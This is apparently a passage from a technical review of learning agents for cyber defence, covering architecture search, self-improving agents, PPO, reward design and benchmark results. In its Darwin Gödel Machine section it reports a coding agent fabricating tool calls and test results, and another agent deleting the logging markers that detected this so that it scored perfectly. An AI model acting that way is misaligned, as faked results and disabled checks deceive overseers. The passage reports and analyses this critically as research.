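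More recent work tries to score networks with less computation. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) scores a network before any training by measuring how its responses to different inputs correlate. This avoids most of the computation, but the score is only a prediction of how well the trained network will perform.

### Language models as architects

Several recent systems have a language model write each candidate architecture as program code, so nobody has to list the permitted operations in advance. People still set limits on the search. In *EvoTreeNAD* (2026), the language model receives hard constraints, such as a maximum number of weights, and can also receive earlier designs with their training logs. It then proposes several new designs, while the task, the evaluator and the reported measure stay fixed.

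*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, ASI-Arch. It searches for better forms of linear attention, a family of language-model designs that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory instead of comparing every word with every other. One component picks one of the ten best designs so far and writes a modified version, using notes on about 100 research papers. A second trains the new design and fixes coding errors, and a third analyses the results for use in later rounds.

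ASI-Arch tested 1,773 designs as small models with 20 million weights. Of these, 1,350 did better than DeltaNet, the human design it started from. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 at a larger size, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The project took about 20,000 GPU hours. Over 14 benchmarks, the best design beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points, while Mamba2, a strong human design, beat it by 0.34.

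An early version of the paper presented this as artificial superintelligence for AI research, and sceptical readers replied that random variation could explain the winners. The current figures partly support that objection. The best design gained 1.52 points on the eight benchmarks used to guide the search but only 0.25 on the six new ones. Scores on single benchmarks also vary widely. Gated DeltaNet, a later human refinement of DeltaNet, scored 6.6 points below it on a test of yes-or-no questions, which accounts for most of its lower average. With that much variation, a lead of less than one point is weak evidence unless it holds across repeated training runs with different random seeds.

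The five finalist designs also trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and needed 42 to 99% more memory. Their benefits would not justify the extra time and memory for an agent on a vehicle's small computer.

The claim that the search needed no human intuition is also too strong. Xu and colleagues used a language model to trace the origin of each design idea. It attributed about half of the ideas to the research papers and 10% to original thinking, and the original share fell to 6.6% among the best 105 designs. Xu and colleagues reply that reliance on established knowledge is desirable in such a specialised field. That is reasonable, but it means that ASI-Arch recombines human ideas, albeit skilfully. A third of each design's score also came from a language model's rating of qualities such as elegance and novelty, and this rating counted for more as the search went on.

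*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same architecture result again and extends the method to selecting training data and designing learning algorithms. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more careful test. The test used a team of 16 agents, all running on the language model GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile of a different scientific field. The team had 80 turns and trained 63 candidates of 150 million weights each. Every candidate received the same amount of computation, so a design that needed more computation to process the same text had to learn from less text. The researchers' program rejected any design that trained at least 20% more slowly than the baseline, GDN2.

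The winner, CFDN, extends GDN2 with a second memory that supplies the same context to every query. The table compares the two designs' percent accuracy on finding facts in a long text and on answering common-sense questions. The quick tests guided the search, and the full tests came afterwards.

| Test | GDN2 | CFDN |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, quick test during the search | 28.9 | 50.0 |
| Retrieval, full test | 25.8 | 29.8 |
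| Retrieval, full test at 1.3 billion weights | 66.9 | 67.3 |
| Common sense, quick test during the search | 44.5 | 44.6 |
| Common sense, full test | 43.6 | 43.3 |
| Common sense, full test at 1.3 billion weights | 52.7 | 54.5 |

CFDN is probably a real improvement over GDN2, since at the larger size it also did better at predicting text and at retrieval from real documents. But its 21-point lead in retrieval came from a quick test that only checked whether the model would predict the right continuation. The lead shrank to four points when the model had to produce the answers itself, and almost disappeared in the larger model.

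The choice of score also affected the result. When Liu, An and colleagues scored candidates only on predicting text in a separate run, the resulting design was much better than CFDN on one of the two prediction tests, but worse on the other and on retrieval and common sense. An agent searching for a better defender would face the same problem if its score measured only the number of alerts it handled, for example.

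In both projects, the language models designed other, much smaller networks. No agent changed its own architecture, and GPT-6 Astra had the same structure after the search as before.

### Networks that grow

A growing network changes its structure during training. In cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere introduced in 1990, the network starts without hidden units. When the error stops falling, the program creates several candidate units and trains each one so that its output correlates with the remaining error. It adds the best candidate to the network, freezes that unit's incoming weights and resumes training the output layer. It repeats these steps until the error is small enough.

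Adding units to a network that is already in use could disturb what it does. Net2Net, a method from 2015, avoids this by copying an existing unit and dividing its outgoing weights between the copies. For example, a unit with an outgoing weight of 0.8 becomes two identical units with outgoing weights of 0.4 each. The next layer receives the same total as before, so the network's behaviour does not change at first. A little random noise then makes the copies differ, and further training can give them different roles.

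Other methods enlarge the network when the task changes. Progressive neural networks, which DeepMind researchers proposed in 2016, add a new set of layers for each task. The old layers keep their weights, which prevents forgetting, and the new layers can use their outputs. However, the network gets larger with every task, even if the new task hardly differs from an old one. In dynamically expandable networks, from 2017, the program first trains the existing units on the new task. If the error stays above a set threshold, it adds a fixed number of units to each layer and then removes the unnecessary ones.

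These triggers are hard to carry over to network defence. Progressive networks need an external signal that a new task has begun, and an attacker who changes methods gives none. The other methods need to measure error, which requires correct answers. A defender trained by reinforcement learning has only its reward, and a fall in reward might come from a new attack, an unusually busy day or a broken sensor. Extra units would help only if the neural network were too small to represent a good response, and they cannot supply information that the sensors never recorded. A new computer joining the defended network is not a reason to add units either, because a graph neural network such as King and colleagues' can already accept it.

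### Learning rules found by a program

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people write the formula that turns experience into changes of the weights. A program can search for this formula too. Let θ stand for the agent's weights and η for the adjustable numbers in the learning rule. One update is then:

θ′ = θ + f(θ, experience; η)

In an inner loop, agents learn by applying the rule f many times. In an outer loop, the program changes η so that agents that learn with f collect more reward.

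Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, considered it an open question whether such a search could replace basic human concepts such as the value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave a much stronger answer in *Nature*. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they used the experience of many agents in many environments to find a rule that updates both an agent's policy and a set of predictions. They did not specify what the predictions should mean, but analysis showed that the predictions carried information about events some way ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the policy would become.

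The first version of the rule, Disco57, beat the hand-designed rules on the Atari video games, a standard benchmark. According to a 2026 summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, it also worked on three game benchmarks that were not used to discover it, and a second version, discovered using more varied environments, did better. This is good evidence that a discovered rule can be useful in new environments. However, none of these benchmarks has an opponent who studies the learner and changes tactics to exploit it.

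Network defence has more in common with games in which each side hides information from the other. Google DeepMind has also searched for learning rules for these games, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly revise program code. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve found a new variant of an established method, and that its discoveries outperformed the best earlier algorithms. It remains unclear which way of searching for rules works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a "severe lack of comparison" between the different approaches.

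A defender could use a discovered rule without changing its architecture. The compute-intensive search would run beforehand, and the agent would receive the finished rule in place of a hand-written one.

### Agents that rewrite their own program

The idea of a self-rewriting agent goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that may change any part of its own code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it makes a change only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice. For example, a seemingly useful testing tool could confuse the language model of the coding agent that receives it. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), tests each change instead of requiring a proof.

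The DGM starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, two simple tools and the program code that connects them. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection, and a large number of existing offspring lowers it.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
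3. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it goes on to a larger set, and on one of the benchmarks the best agents face 200 tasks.
4. Every agent that can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, and can become a parent later.

The archive allows branching, so one bad change does not end the search. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents. A version without the archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse. A version in which the original agent made all the modifications also did worse, which is the evidence that the agents had become better at improving agents.

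After 80 rounds, the share of solved tasks had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had acquired tools for editing single lines instead of whole files, and a routine that made several attempts at a task and chose the best. The gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. But the Polyglot score had reached 38% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared on the full benchmark.

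Zhang and colleagues kept the DGM's neural network, a language model, frozen and left training a new one to future work because of the expense. They also fixed the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In the terms used here, the DGM changes an agent's tools and working methods but not its architecture.

One experiment shows how such a search can go wrong. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passed tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to try to fix this. Their program put markers in the log whenever the agent used a tool, and counted an invention if the markers appeared in the model's own text. The maximum score was 2. One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, including a filter that removed invented calls. Another reached 2 after only two modifications by deleting the code that wrote the markers,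 so the inventions continued but were no longer detected.

The agent had been told not to change the markers and could not see the scoring code. Its edit replaced the markers with a tidier log format, so it may not have been trying to cheat. The search would have favoured the change either way, because selection depends only on the score. Zhang and colleagues add that such cases were more common when agents could read the scoring code.

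Later systems have relaxed some of the DGM's limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for modifying the agent can itself be modified. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, credits Live-SWE-Agent with being the first software agent to change itself while working on a problem, mainly by making new tools. Of these systems, Live-SWE-Agent comes closest to adapting during operation, but it too changes the code around a language model, and it works on software faults, which do not adapt to the agent as an adversary would.

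### Why live defenders do not do this

Security researchers have mostly used architecture search to design detectors. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026) starts with a "supernet", an oversized network that contains many possible smaller ones. The method trains the whole supernet to detect ransomware, then removes redundant parts step by step until a small, fast network remains. *Hardware-Aware Neural Architecture Search for Encrypted Traffic Classification on Resource-Constrained Devices* (2025) applies search to traffic models for small devices. Both methods produce classifiers, which do not choose how to respond to what they detect.

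There appears to be no published case of an agent changing its neural architecture while defending a live network. An obscure or secret one could exist, but that is unlikely because the obstacles are large and Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that even chooses its responses by reinforcement learning.

Computing cost is the most obvious. ASI-Arch spent more than five GPU hours on each of its smallest candidates, and one DGM run on SWE-bench took two weeks. A defender's network is usually far smaller than a language model, but luck in training makes candidates hard to compare. Rice and colleagues' retrained copies of KEEP, for example, differed widely in score although their architecture was the same. If retrained copies vary with a standard deviation s, and the program trains n copies of each of two architectures, the standard error of the difference between their average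 scores is:

s · √(2/n)

Suppose s is 60 points and the new architecture is truly 30 points better. The program then needs 32 copies of each architecture for the difference to be twice its standard error. Running that many copies is feasible in a data centre, but hardly on the battlefield devices Kott and Stump have in mind.

A trusted score is harder to obtain than computing time. The CAGE 2 reward depends on which hosts the attacker controls, which can be known for certain only in a simulator. On a working network, a lack of alerts may mean that there is no intruder or that the agent missed one. A search that rewards fewer alerts could therefore select an architecture that is worse at detecting attacks, much as the DGM selected the agent without markers. Deliberate test attacks would give a more reliable score, but only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of.

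Feedback from a real network is also slow, because serious intrusions are rare and an intruder may stay hidden for weeks. If a network suffered one serious intrusion a month, comparing two architectures on 20 intrusions each would take more than three years, and the attackers would have changed their methods by then. The DGM could test 80 agents in two weeks because a programming task can be scored quickly and stays the same for every agent. It could also keep bad versions in its archive without much risk, whereas a bad version in charge of a real network might let an attacker in.

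The practical approach is to search in a simulator and install only the best architecture found, after repeating the tests or proofs applied to the old neural network. The result depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real computer network. Operators could also run the new version alongside the old one for a while without letting the new one act. This would show whether the new version detects more intrusions, but not whether it responds better, because the intruder would be reacting only to the old version's actions.

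## How an agent learns which defensive action to take

What a defender learns by trial and error depends heavily on the reward and on how much of the network it can observe.

### One training run

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, trained defenders in MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2. The defender can do nothing, monitor the network, analyse a host for malware, remove malicious programs from a host, restore a host from a clean copy, or place a decoy. Counting each target and decoy type separately gives 145 actions. In CAGE 4, a defender can also isolate zones of the network by blocking traffic between them.

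The neural network's weights start out random, so the agent's first choices are close to random. Suppose the attacker breaks into an employee's computer and sets off an alert. The neural network receives the 52 ones and zeros that describe the 13 hosts and outputs a probability for each action. The training program draws one action according to these probabilities, so the agent sometimes tries an unlikely one. The simulator carries out the chosen action, such as restoring the computer, along with the attacker's move. It then returns a reward and a new observation. After a batch of steps, often one or two thousand, the program adjusts the weights, discards the batch and collects a new one with the updated policy. Bates and colleagues trained each MiniCAGE agent for 2.5 million steps, or 25,000 games of 100 steps.

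*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) gives some typical reward values: −2 when the attacker controls a host, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for not intervening. With 20 steps left in the game, a defender that ignores one compromised computer scores 20 × (−2 + 0.1) = −38. A defender that restores the computer immediately scores −3 in the first step and +0.1 in each of the other 19, for a total of −1.1.

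The agent takes only one of these two actions in any game, so it cannot compare them directly. A second output of the neural network therefore estimates the total reward still to come. If the estimate was −15 and the agent then collected −5, the action did 10 points better than expected. This difference is called the advantage. Programs usually blend the observed rewards with later estimates to reduce the effect of luck. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

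### How PPO limits each update

A single batch can be misleading. If the attacker happened to fail several times just after the agent placed a decoy, a large update could turn the agent into one that does little except place decoys, and the next batch would then contain almost no evidence about anything else. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017 and which most of these defenders use, limits how much the program gains from changing the policy in one update. It compares the probability of the chosen action a, given the observation o, under the new and the old policy:

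ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

The program then adjusts the weights to increase the average of this quantity over the batch:

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here A is the advantage, and "clip" replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A common choice for ε is 0.2, which gives limits of 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows what happens if the old policy restored the computer with a probability of 0.20.

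| Advantage A | New probability | Ratio ρ | ρA | Clipped ρ times A | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0.24 | 1.2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| +10 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| −10 | 0.16 | 0.8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| −10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | −5 | −8 | −8 |
| −10 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −15 | −12 | −15 |

When restoring went well, raising its probability from 0.20 to 0.24 improves the objective, but raising it further to 0.30 adds nothing. When restoring went badly, lowering its probability below 0.16 also adds nothing. The last row covers a bad action that has become more likely, perhaps because other examples in the batch changed the same weights. Taking the smaller value keeps the full penalty there, so reversing the change still improves the objective. PPO does not strictly cap the change in policy, because those other examples can still move a probability past the limits.

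The method's results are sensitive to several such settings. McFadden and colleagues changed the clipping limit, the learning rate and the discount factor one at a time in MiniCAGE, training 20 agents for each version, and found that a single change could drastically alter the final scores. Scores levelled off by about 2 to 2.5 million steps with the default settings or a different clipping limit. With a different learning rate or discount factor, they were still rising when training stopped.

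### When the reward is wrong

PPO increases whatever the reward measures. Simple arithmetic reproduces McFadden and colleagues' example of a defender that locks every account. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 accounts, an attacker usually takes over five of them, and the reward is −1 for each stolen account. A defender that leaves everyone logged in scores −5. One that locks all 1,000 accounts scores 0, the best possible result, although nobody can work. A penalty for locking accounts helps only if it is large enough. At 0.001 points per account, locking them all scores −1, which is still better than −5. At 0.01 points, it scores −10, and the agent has to look for a more selective defence.

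Designers tend to write dense rewards, which combine many penalties and bonuses and give the agent feedback at almost every step. The designer must decide how much each penalty or bonus counts relative to the others, such as how many minutes of lost work are as bad as one stolen password, and may get this wrong. A sparse reward depends on only one or two conditions, so it requires fewer of these judgements, but an agent that rarely meets the conditions may learn nothing.

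Bates and colleagues tested both kinds. They trained 25 agents for each reward and setting and evaluated every agent over 1,000 games. Because the agents had different rewards, they scored them all by the number of compromised hosts. This count includes hosts that the attacker took and the defender recovered within the same step, which the usual scores leave out. The table gives the average number per step, where lower is better. The first column of results comes from Yawning Titan, set up as a chain of 2 to 50 computers, and the others come from MiniCAGE.

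| Reward | Yawning Titan | MiniCAGE | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: +1 while the network is secure | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| Sparse: the same, and −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse: only −1 for the worst outcome | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| The simulator's usual dense reward | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the network is "secure" when the attacker controls no computers, and the worst outcome is that the attacker controls all of them. In MiniCAGE, the network can count as secure even if the attacker keeps its foothold in the user subnet, and the worst outcome is an attack on the critical server's operation.

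In Yawning Titan, both reward functions that give points for a secure network did much better than the dense one. They worked partly because each game starts with a secure network, so even an untrained agent collects some reward. The purely negative reward failed because the worst outcome becomes rarer as a defender improves, which leaves the agent less and less to learn from.

The results from MiniCAGE are more mixed than the paper's summary, which credits sparse rewards with "lower-risk policies". The average improvement from sparse rewards was small, and in the worst 5% of cases the attacker held about a third fewer hosts under the dense reward. Agents trained with the simplest sparse reward also let the attacker disrupt the critical server 0.28 times per game, compared with 0.03 times for the dense reward. But they let the attacker gain administrator control of hosts in the enterprise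 subnet only 1.3 times per game, compared with 21.8 for the dense reward. Bates and colleagues consider the sparse-reward policy better aligned with the goals of network security. An operator who cares mainly about the critical server would disagree, and a score that counts every host equally cannot resolve that disagreement. The study does show that agents can learn to use the disruptive restore action sparingly without an explicit penalty for it.

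### Why one alarm is not enough

Even with a perfect reward, an agent would not know which alarms are real. Suppose a network produces ten million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so just under 1% of its alarms are real. If a defender restored a machine after every alarm and each restoration took ten minutes, about 70 machines would be out of service at any moment.

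With Hicks and colleagues' reward values and 20 steps left, restoring a computer gains 36.9 points if the attacker controls it and loses 1.1 points if not, so restoring is worthwhile when the chance that the attacker controls it exceeds about 3%. A single alarm from this detector leaves the chance below that threshold.

The agent has to combine several pieces of evidence. If a second detector with the same error rates checked all the flagged events, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, it would confirm 98 of the true alarms and about 10 of the false ones, so 91% of double alarms would be real. In practice the mistakes are rarely independent, since one administrator's remote login may trigger both detectors. The second piece of evidence may also arrive minutes after the first, so an agent that responds only to its latest observation can't connect the two. If the agent has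 no internal memory, designers can include recent observations in its input.

McFadden and colleagues found that 40 of their 66 papers had not dealt properly with partial observability, and eight of those acknowledged the problem but did not address it. Designers can also accidentally make partial observability worse. One published agent that tests websites for weaknesses received the same input for several different situations. When McFadden and colleagues gave each situation its own input, the share of weaknesses the agent found rose from 75% to 85%, although the confidence intervals overlap.

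### Five defenders in CAGE 4

Entries based on PPO won the first two CAGE challenges, each of which had a single defender, according to the review *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023). *Beyond CAGE* (2022) reports that the first winner trained one policy against each of the two active attackers and a third to choose between those policies. In *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a winning entry played 1,000 games of 100 steps and lost an average of 8.1 points against the direct attacker, B-line, and 4.6 against Meander. The defender loses 10 points for each step that an attacker controls the critical server, so on average the attacker held it for less than one step per game.

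CAGE 4 assigns each of its five agents a part of the network to defend. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* describes two deployed networks, each with a restricted and an operational zone, and a headquarters with public, administrative and office zones. Four agents defend one deployed zone each, and the fifth defends all of headquarters. Each agent sees only its own area, but at every step it can send the others eight bits. The rules don't define what the bits mean. The paper proposes a code in which five bits show which agents' areas suspicious activity is coming from, two give the worst level of compromise in the sender's area, and one shows whether the sender is busy. The message 10000111 would mean that an attack is coming from agent 0's area, that the intruder has administrator rights on a host in the sender's area, and that the sender is still carrying out an action.

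An agent cannot respond elsewhere until its current action finishes. Restoring a host takes five steps, removing malware three, and analysing a host or placing a decoy two. The attacker needs four steps to break into a host, so it can take another one while an agent restores the wrong machine. The shared reward also makes learning harder. If one agent misses an intrusion, all five receive the same penalty, so many games are needed to learn whose actions were at fault.

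Despite this, the two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have learned to lose far fewer points than a team that does nothing, which loses about 6,593 per game. KEEP lost 194 on the challenge's leaderboard, and H-MARL Expert's developers report a loss of 130. Rice and colleagues reproduced both results to within about two points. KEEP's original entry did not use the eight-bit messages.

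Most of the score difference between KEEP and H-MARL Expert comes from how often they restore hosts. KEEP restores a host about 77 times per game and H-MARL Expert about 37 times. The one-point penalty for each restoration accounts for 40 of the 51 points that separated them in Rice and colleagues' paired games. Only 45.6% of KEEP's restorations were correct by its own criterion, which suggests that it lost many points to false alarms.

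Luck also has a large effect. Like the agent in the training run above, KEEP draws its actions at random from the probabilities it computes. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation between its games to these draws and what followed from them, and the rest to differences between the scenarios. An average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points, while the top two entries on the leaderboard are 4.65 points apart. If their scores vary as much as KEEP's, the order of the top two could be chance. When Rice and colleagues removed the randomness by making KEEP always take its most probable action, it lost 552 points per game instead of 187. Both defenders also lost about six times as much against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services.

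### How far to trust the results

McFadden and colleagues defined 11 methodological pitfalls and checked 66 papers for them, with two reviewers per paper. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. The most common, found in 71% of the papers, was failing to show that training had reached a stable policy. Two thirds of the papers did not properly examine how much results vary between training runs, and 41% tested their agents in oversimplified environments.

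The average includes partial cases, such as a paper that mentions a problem but does not address it. Counting only the pitfalls that the reviewers judged fully present gives about three per paper, based on the published percentages. Only seven of the reviewed papers are about network defence, and the review excludes systems with several learning agents, such as those in CAGE 4. It is still a strong warning, because the reviewers chose papers that came from leading conferences or had many citations, and gave them the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases.

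In a simulator, attacker and defender take turns within each step, and one of McFadden and colleagues' experiments shows that who moves first can matter a lot, though few readers would notice this detail. They trained agents in MiniCAGE with each order, and with a random one, then tested them in both fixed orders. The best score is zero.

| Order in training | Tested with defender first | Tested with attacker first |
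|---|---|---|
| Defender first | −17.2 | −72.7 |
| Attacker first | −21.0 | −15.8 |
| Random | −19.9 | −28.4 |

The defenders trained to move first lost more than four times as many points when the attacker moved first, although the network, the attacker and the available actions were the same. This is probably because the attacker then gets an extra move between the defender's observation and response, leaving the defender with outdated information. These agents had never had to allow for that. Agents trained with the attacker moving first coped much better when their order was reversed.

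Bates and colleagues found a similar weakness in Yawning Titan, where a random turn order increased the number of compromised computers under every reward. They recommend random order as the standard test, since real attackers do not wait for their turn. McFadden and colleagues say the defender moves first under CAGE 2's original rule, while Bates and colleagues say the attacker does, although the two papers share several authors.

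### From simulation to real machines

Agents are trained in simulators largely because training on real computers is slow. In *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023) trained attacking agents and cut training time from days or weeks on emulated machines to less than an hour by building a simulator from recorded data. But the agents could fail when the network had more hosts than in training, or when they discovered the hosts in a different order.

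Hicks and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 25 specialists, divide the gap between simulation and reality into two parts. The virtualisation gap covers differences between the simulated and real computers, users and attackers. The modelling gap arises when designers turn a real network into observations, actions, rewards and separate time steps. A perfect copy of the network would close only the virtualisation gap, since an agent could still receive the wrong information or act at the wrong moment. The authors think these modelling choices hold the field back more than learning algorithms such as PPO do.

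*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, September 2026) reports one of the most realistic tests so far. The test used a cyber range, a closed network for exercises, with 37 virtual machines running ordinary Windows and Linux systems. An automated tool carried out the attacks, and in some games simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The defenders could shut down a machine or cut its connections to other parts of the network. They were penalized for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine they made unavailable.

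Nyberg and colleagues trained two graph-based agents with PPO on two million simulated steps. The agents differed only in that one trained with noise, meaning 1% of signs of attack were missing and 1% were false. The researchers compared them with a simple rule that responds to every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in reading security logs. The automated defenders played 134 two-hour games. The table gives the average penalty in the games with simulated employees, where lower is better. The "exploratory" attacker spread widely, while the "guided" one took the fastest route to the payroll server.

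| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned, without noise | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| Learned, with noise | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| People | 2,875 | 2,956 |

The agent trained with noise beat the simple rule against both attackers, even though it had never acted on this network before. The agent trained without noise did worse than the rule every time. It had learned in a simulator where every alert meant an attack, but on the range, employees, administrators and Windows itself triggered false alerts. It shut down or cut off so many machines that its defence did more harm than the attacker.

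Nyberg and colleagues do not give these agents' scores in simulation, so readers cannot calculate exactly how much performance the agents lost in the move. The effect of ordinary users gives some indication. Against the guided attacker, their presence raised the noise-trained agent's costs by about 80% and more than doubled the other learned agent's.

Doing nothing led to the smallest losses against the guided attacker, because shutting machines down carried a large penalty in this scenario and the attacker took few valuable machines. The attack would have had to cause about 30% greater losses before any of the automated defenders was worth using. Even the three people who faced this attacker did no better than doing nothing.

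People had by far the lowest costs against the exploratory attacker, mainly because they ignored false alarms. Their defensive measures cost 1,069 points, compared with 5,565 for the noise-trained agent. Against the guided attacker, however, the noise-trained agent limited the damage slightly better than people did. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but the difference in defensive costs is very large.

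Some problems on the range did not exist in the simulator. Commands to shut down a machine occasionally failed because a queue was full. An early version of the isolation command also cut off the machine's alerts, so the defender could not see what happened there. In early trials, simulated employees kept switching machines back on after the defender had turned them off, until the researchers removed that ability. The attacker's first machine mistakenly had no monitoring software throughout the evaluation, so the defenders could neither observe it nor shut it down. At one stage the researchers credited the defenders with stopping the attack tool, and only found that the tool was barely working when they ran a game with no defence.

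### Language models as defenders

A small agent such as KEEP starts training with random weights and learns only from its simulator. A large language model has already learned representations from large amounts of text, including material about computer security, so developers can use it as a defender without training it on the network. The model can also give a reason for each action in plain language.

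*Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* describes a test of this approach in CAGE 4. At every step, a program turned the agent's observation into text and sent it to the model with a description of the task and the permitted actions. The model replied with an action and a reason. The definitions in that description were important. Before the researchers defined "remove", for instance, the model took it to mean disconnecting the host instead of deleting malicious processes.

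KEEP's agents achieved a better reward than a team made up entirely of language-model agents. They were also about 104 times faster, needing 45 seconds for an experiment that took the fastest language model 78 minutes. Even so, that language model was fast enough for Nyberg and colleagues' range, which allows 30 seconds between decisions. With five agents and 500 steps per game, each of its decisions took no more than about two seconds. For the military vehicles that the NATO group had in mind, relying on a large model running elsewhere is a bigger obstacle than speed, because the link may be down.

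The test is a weak comparison of the two approaches. Each setting ran for only two games, and CAGE 4 scores vary a lot even over 100 games. The researchers also told the models to act as security experts but did not mention the reward, which KEEP had trained on. They chose a prompt with a role and examples because it seemed to help on average. But GPT-4o-mini, the model they then compared with KEEP, had its worst result in their trials when they added the role, losing 3,810 points compared with 2,888 with plain instructions. With so few games, that difference could be chance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

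One weakness came from the setup rather than the models' knowledge of security. The researchers left out the option to do nothing so that the agents would stay active. Rice and colleagues point out that in about a fifth of the 499 decisions the paper analyses from one game, the model ordered an analysis even though its own output stated that it was still placing a decoy. The simulator discards such orders, so these decisions had no effect.

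In another experiment, a language model defended headquarters while four KEEP agents defended the deployed zones. Of the four language models tested at headquarters, o3-mini, which works through a problem before answering, received the fewest penalties but was the slowest.

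## How an agent keeps learning after it is put to use

KEEP and H-MARL Expert are frozen when their developers release them, meaning that their weights no longer change and they stop learning. But the networks they defend keep changing as administrators install new software, employees change their habits, and attackers replace methods that no longer work.

### Why a frozen agent decays

Concept drift is a change over time in what an observation means. Suppose that a remote-control program on an office laptop nearly always belongs to an intruder. The company then starts supporting its staff remotely, and technicians install the same program on every laptop. The agent receives the same alert as before, but it should now do nothing. Many researchers use the term more broadly, for any change in the data that makes a model perform worse. Drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and *Concept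 Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that abrupt drift is the easiest to detect.

The best measurements of decay come from malware detectors, because researchers have large collections of dated programs. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Researchers had usually mixed apps from all years before dividing them into training and test sets, so a detector could learn from malware newer than the apps it was tested on. Two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 out of 1 when tested on mixed years. When they were trained on apps from 2014 and tested month by month on the next two years, their scores averaged 0.58 and 0.32. A deep neural network that used Drebin's features averaged 0.64 in the same test.

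The decline continues over longer periods. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014. Their F1 scores, here out of 100, were 95 to 97 on held-out months of those years, 53 to 59 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 42 to 48 on apps from 2018 to 2025. F1 also depends on how much of the test data is malware, which varied from year to year, so the share of malware that a detector misses is better evidence of the decline. For LightGBM, the detector with the best initial score, this share rose from 1.7% to 64%. Its false alarms became rarer over the same period, so an operator who watched only false alarms would have thought the detector was improving.

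Attackers cause only part of this. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on *LAMDA*, found in *McNdroid* that harmless apps had changed more than malicious ones, especially in how their functions call one another. A detector would therefore probably decay even if nobody tried to evade it. But some of the change is deliberate. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them.

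*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) provides the most detailed recent monthly figures. Every month, each of the ten detectors classified the new apps, received the correct labels for 400 of them and trained on these. From July 2022 to December 2024, every detector still lost between 0.81 and 1.61 F1 points per month. DRMD, which learns by reinforcement learning, had the highest average score, 43.5, and lost 0.93 points per month. If it declined steadily, its score would have fallen from about 57 to 30.

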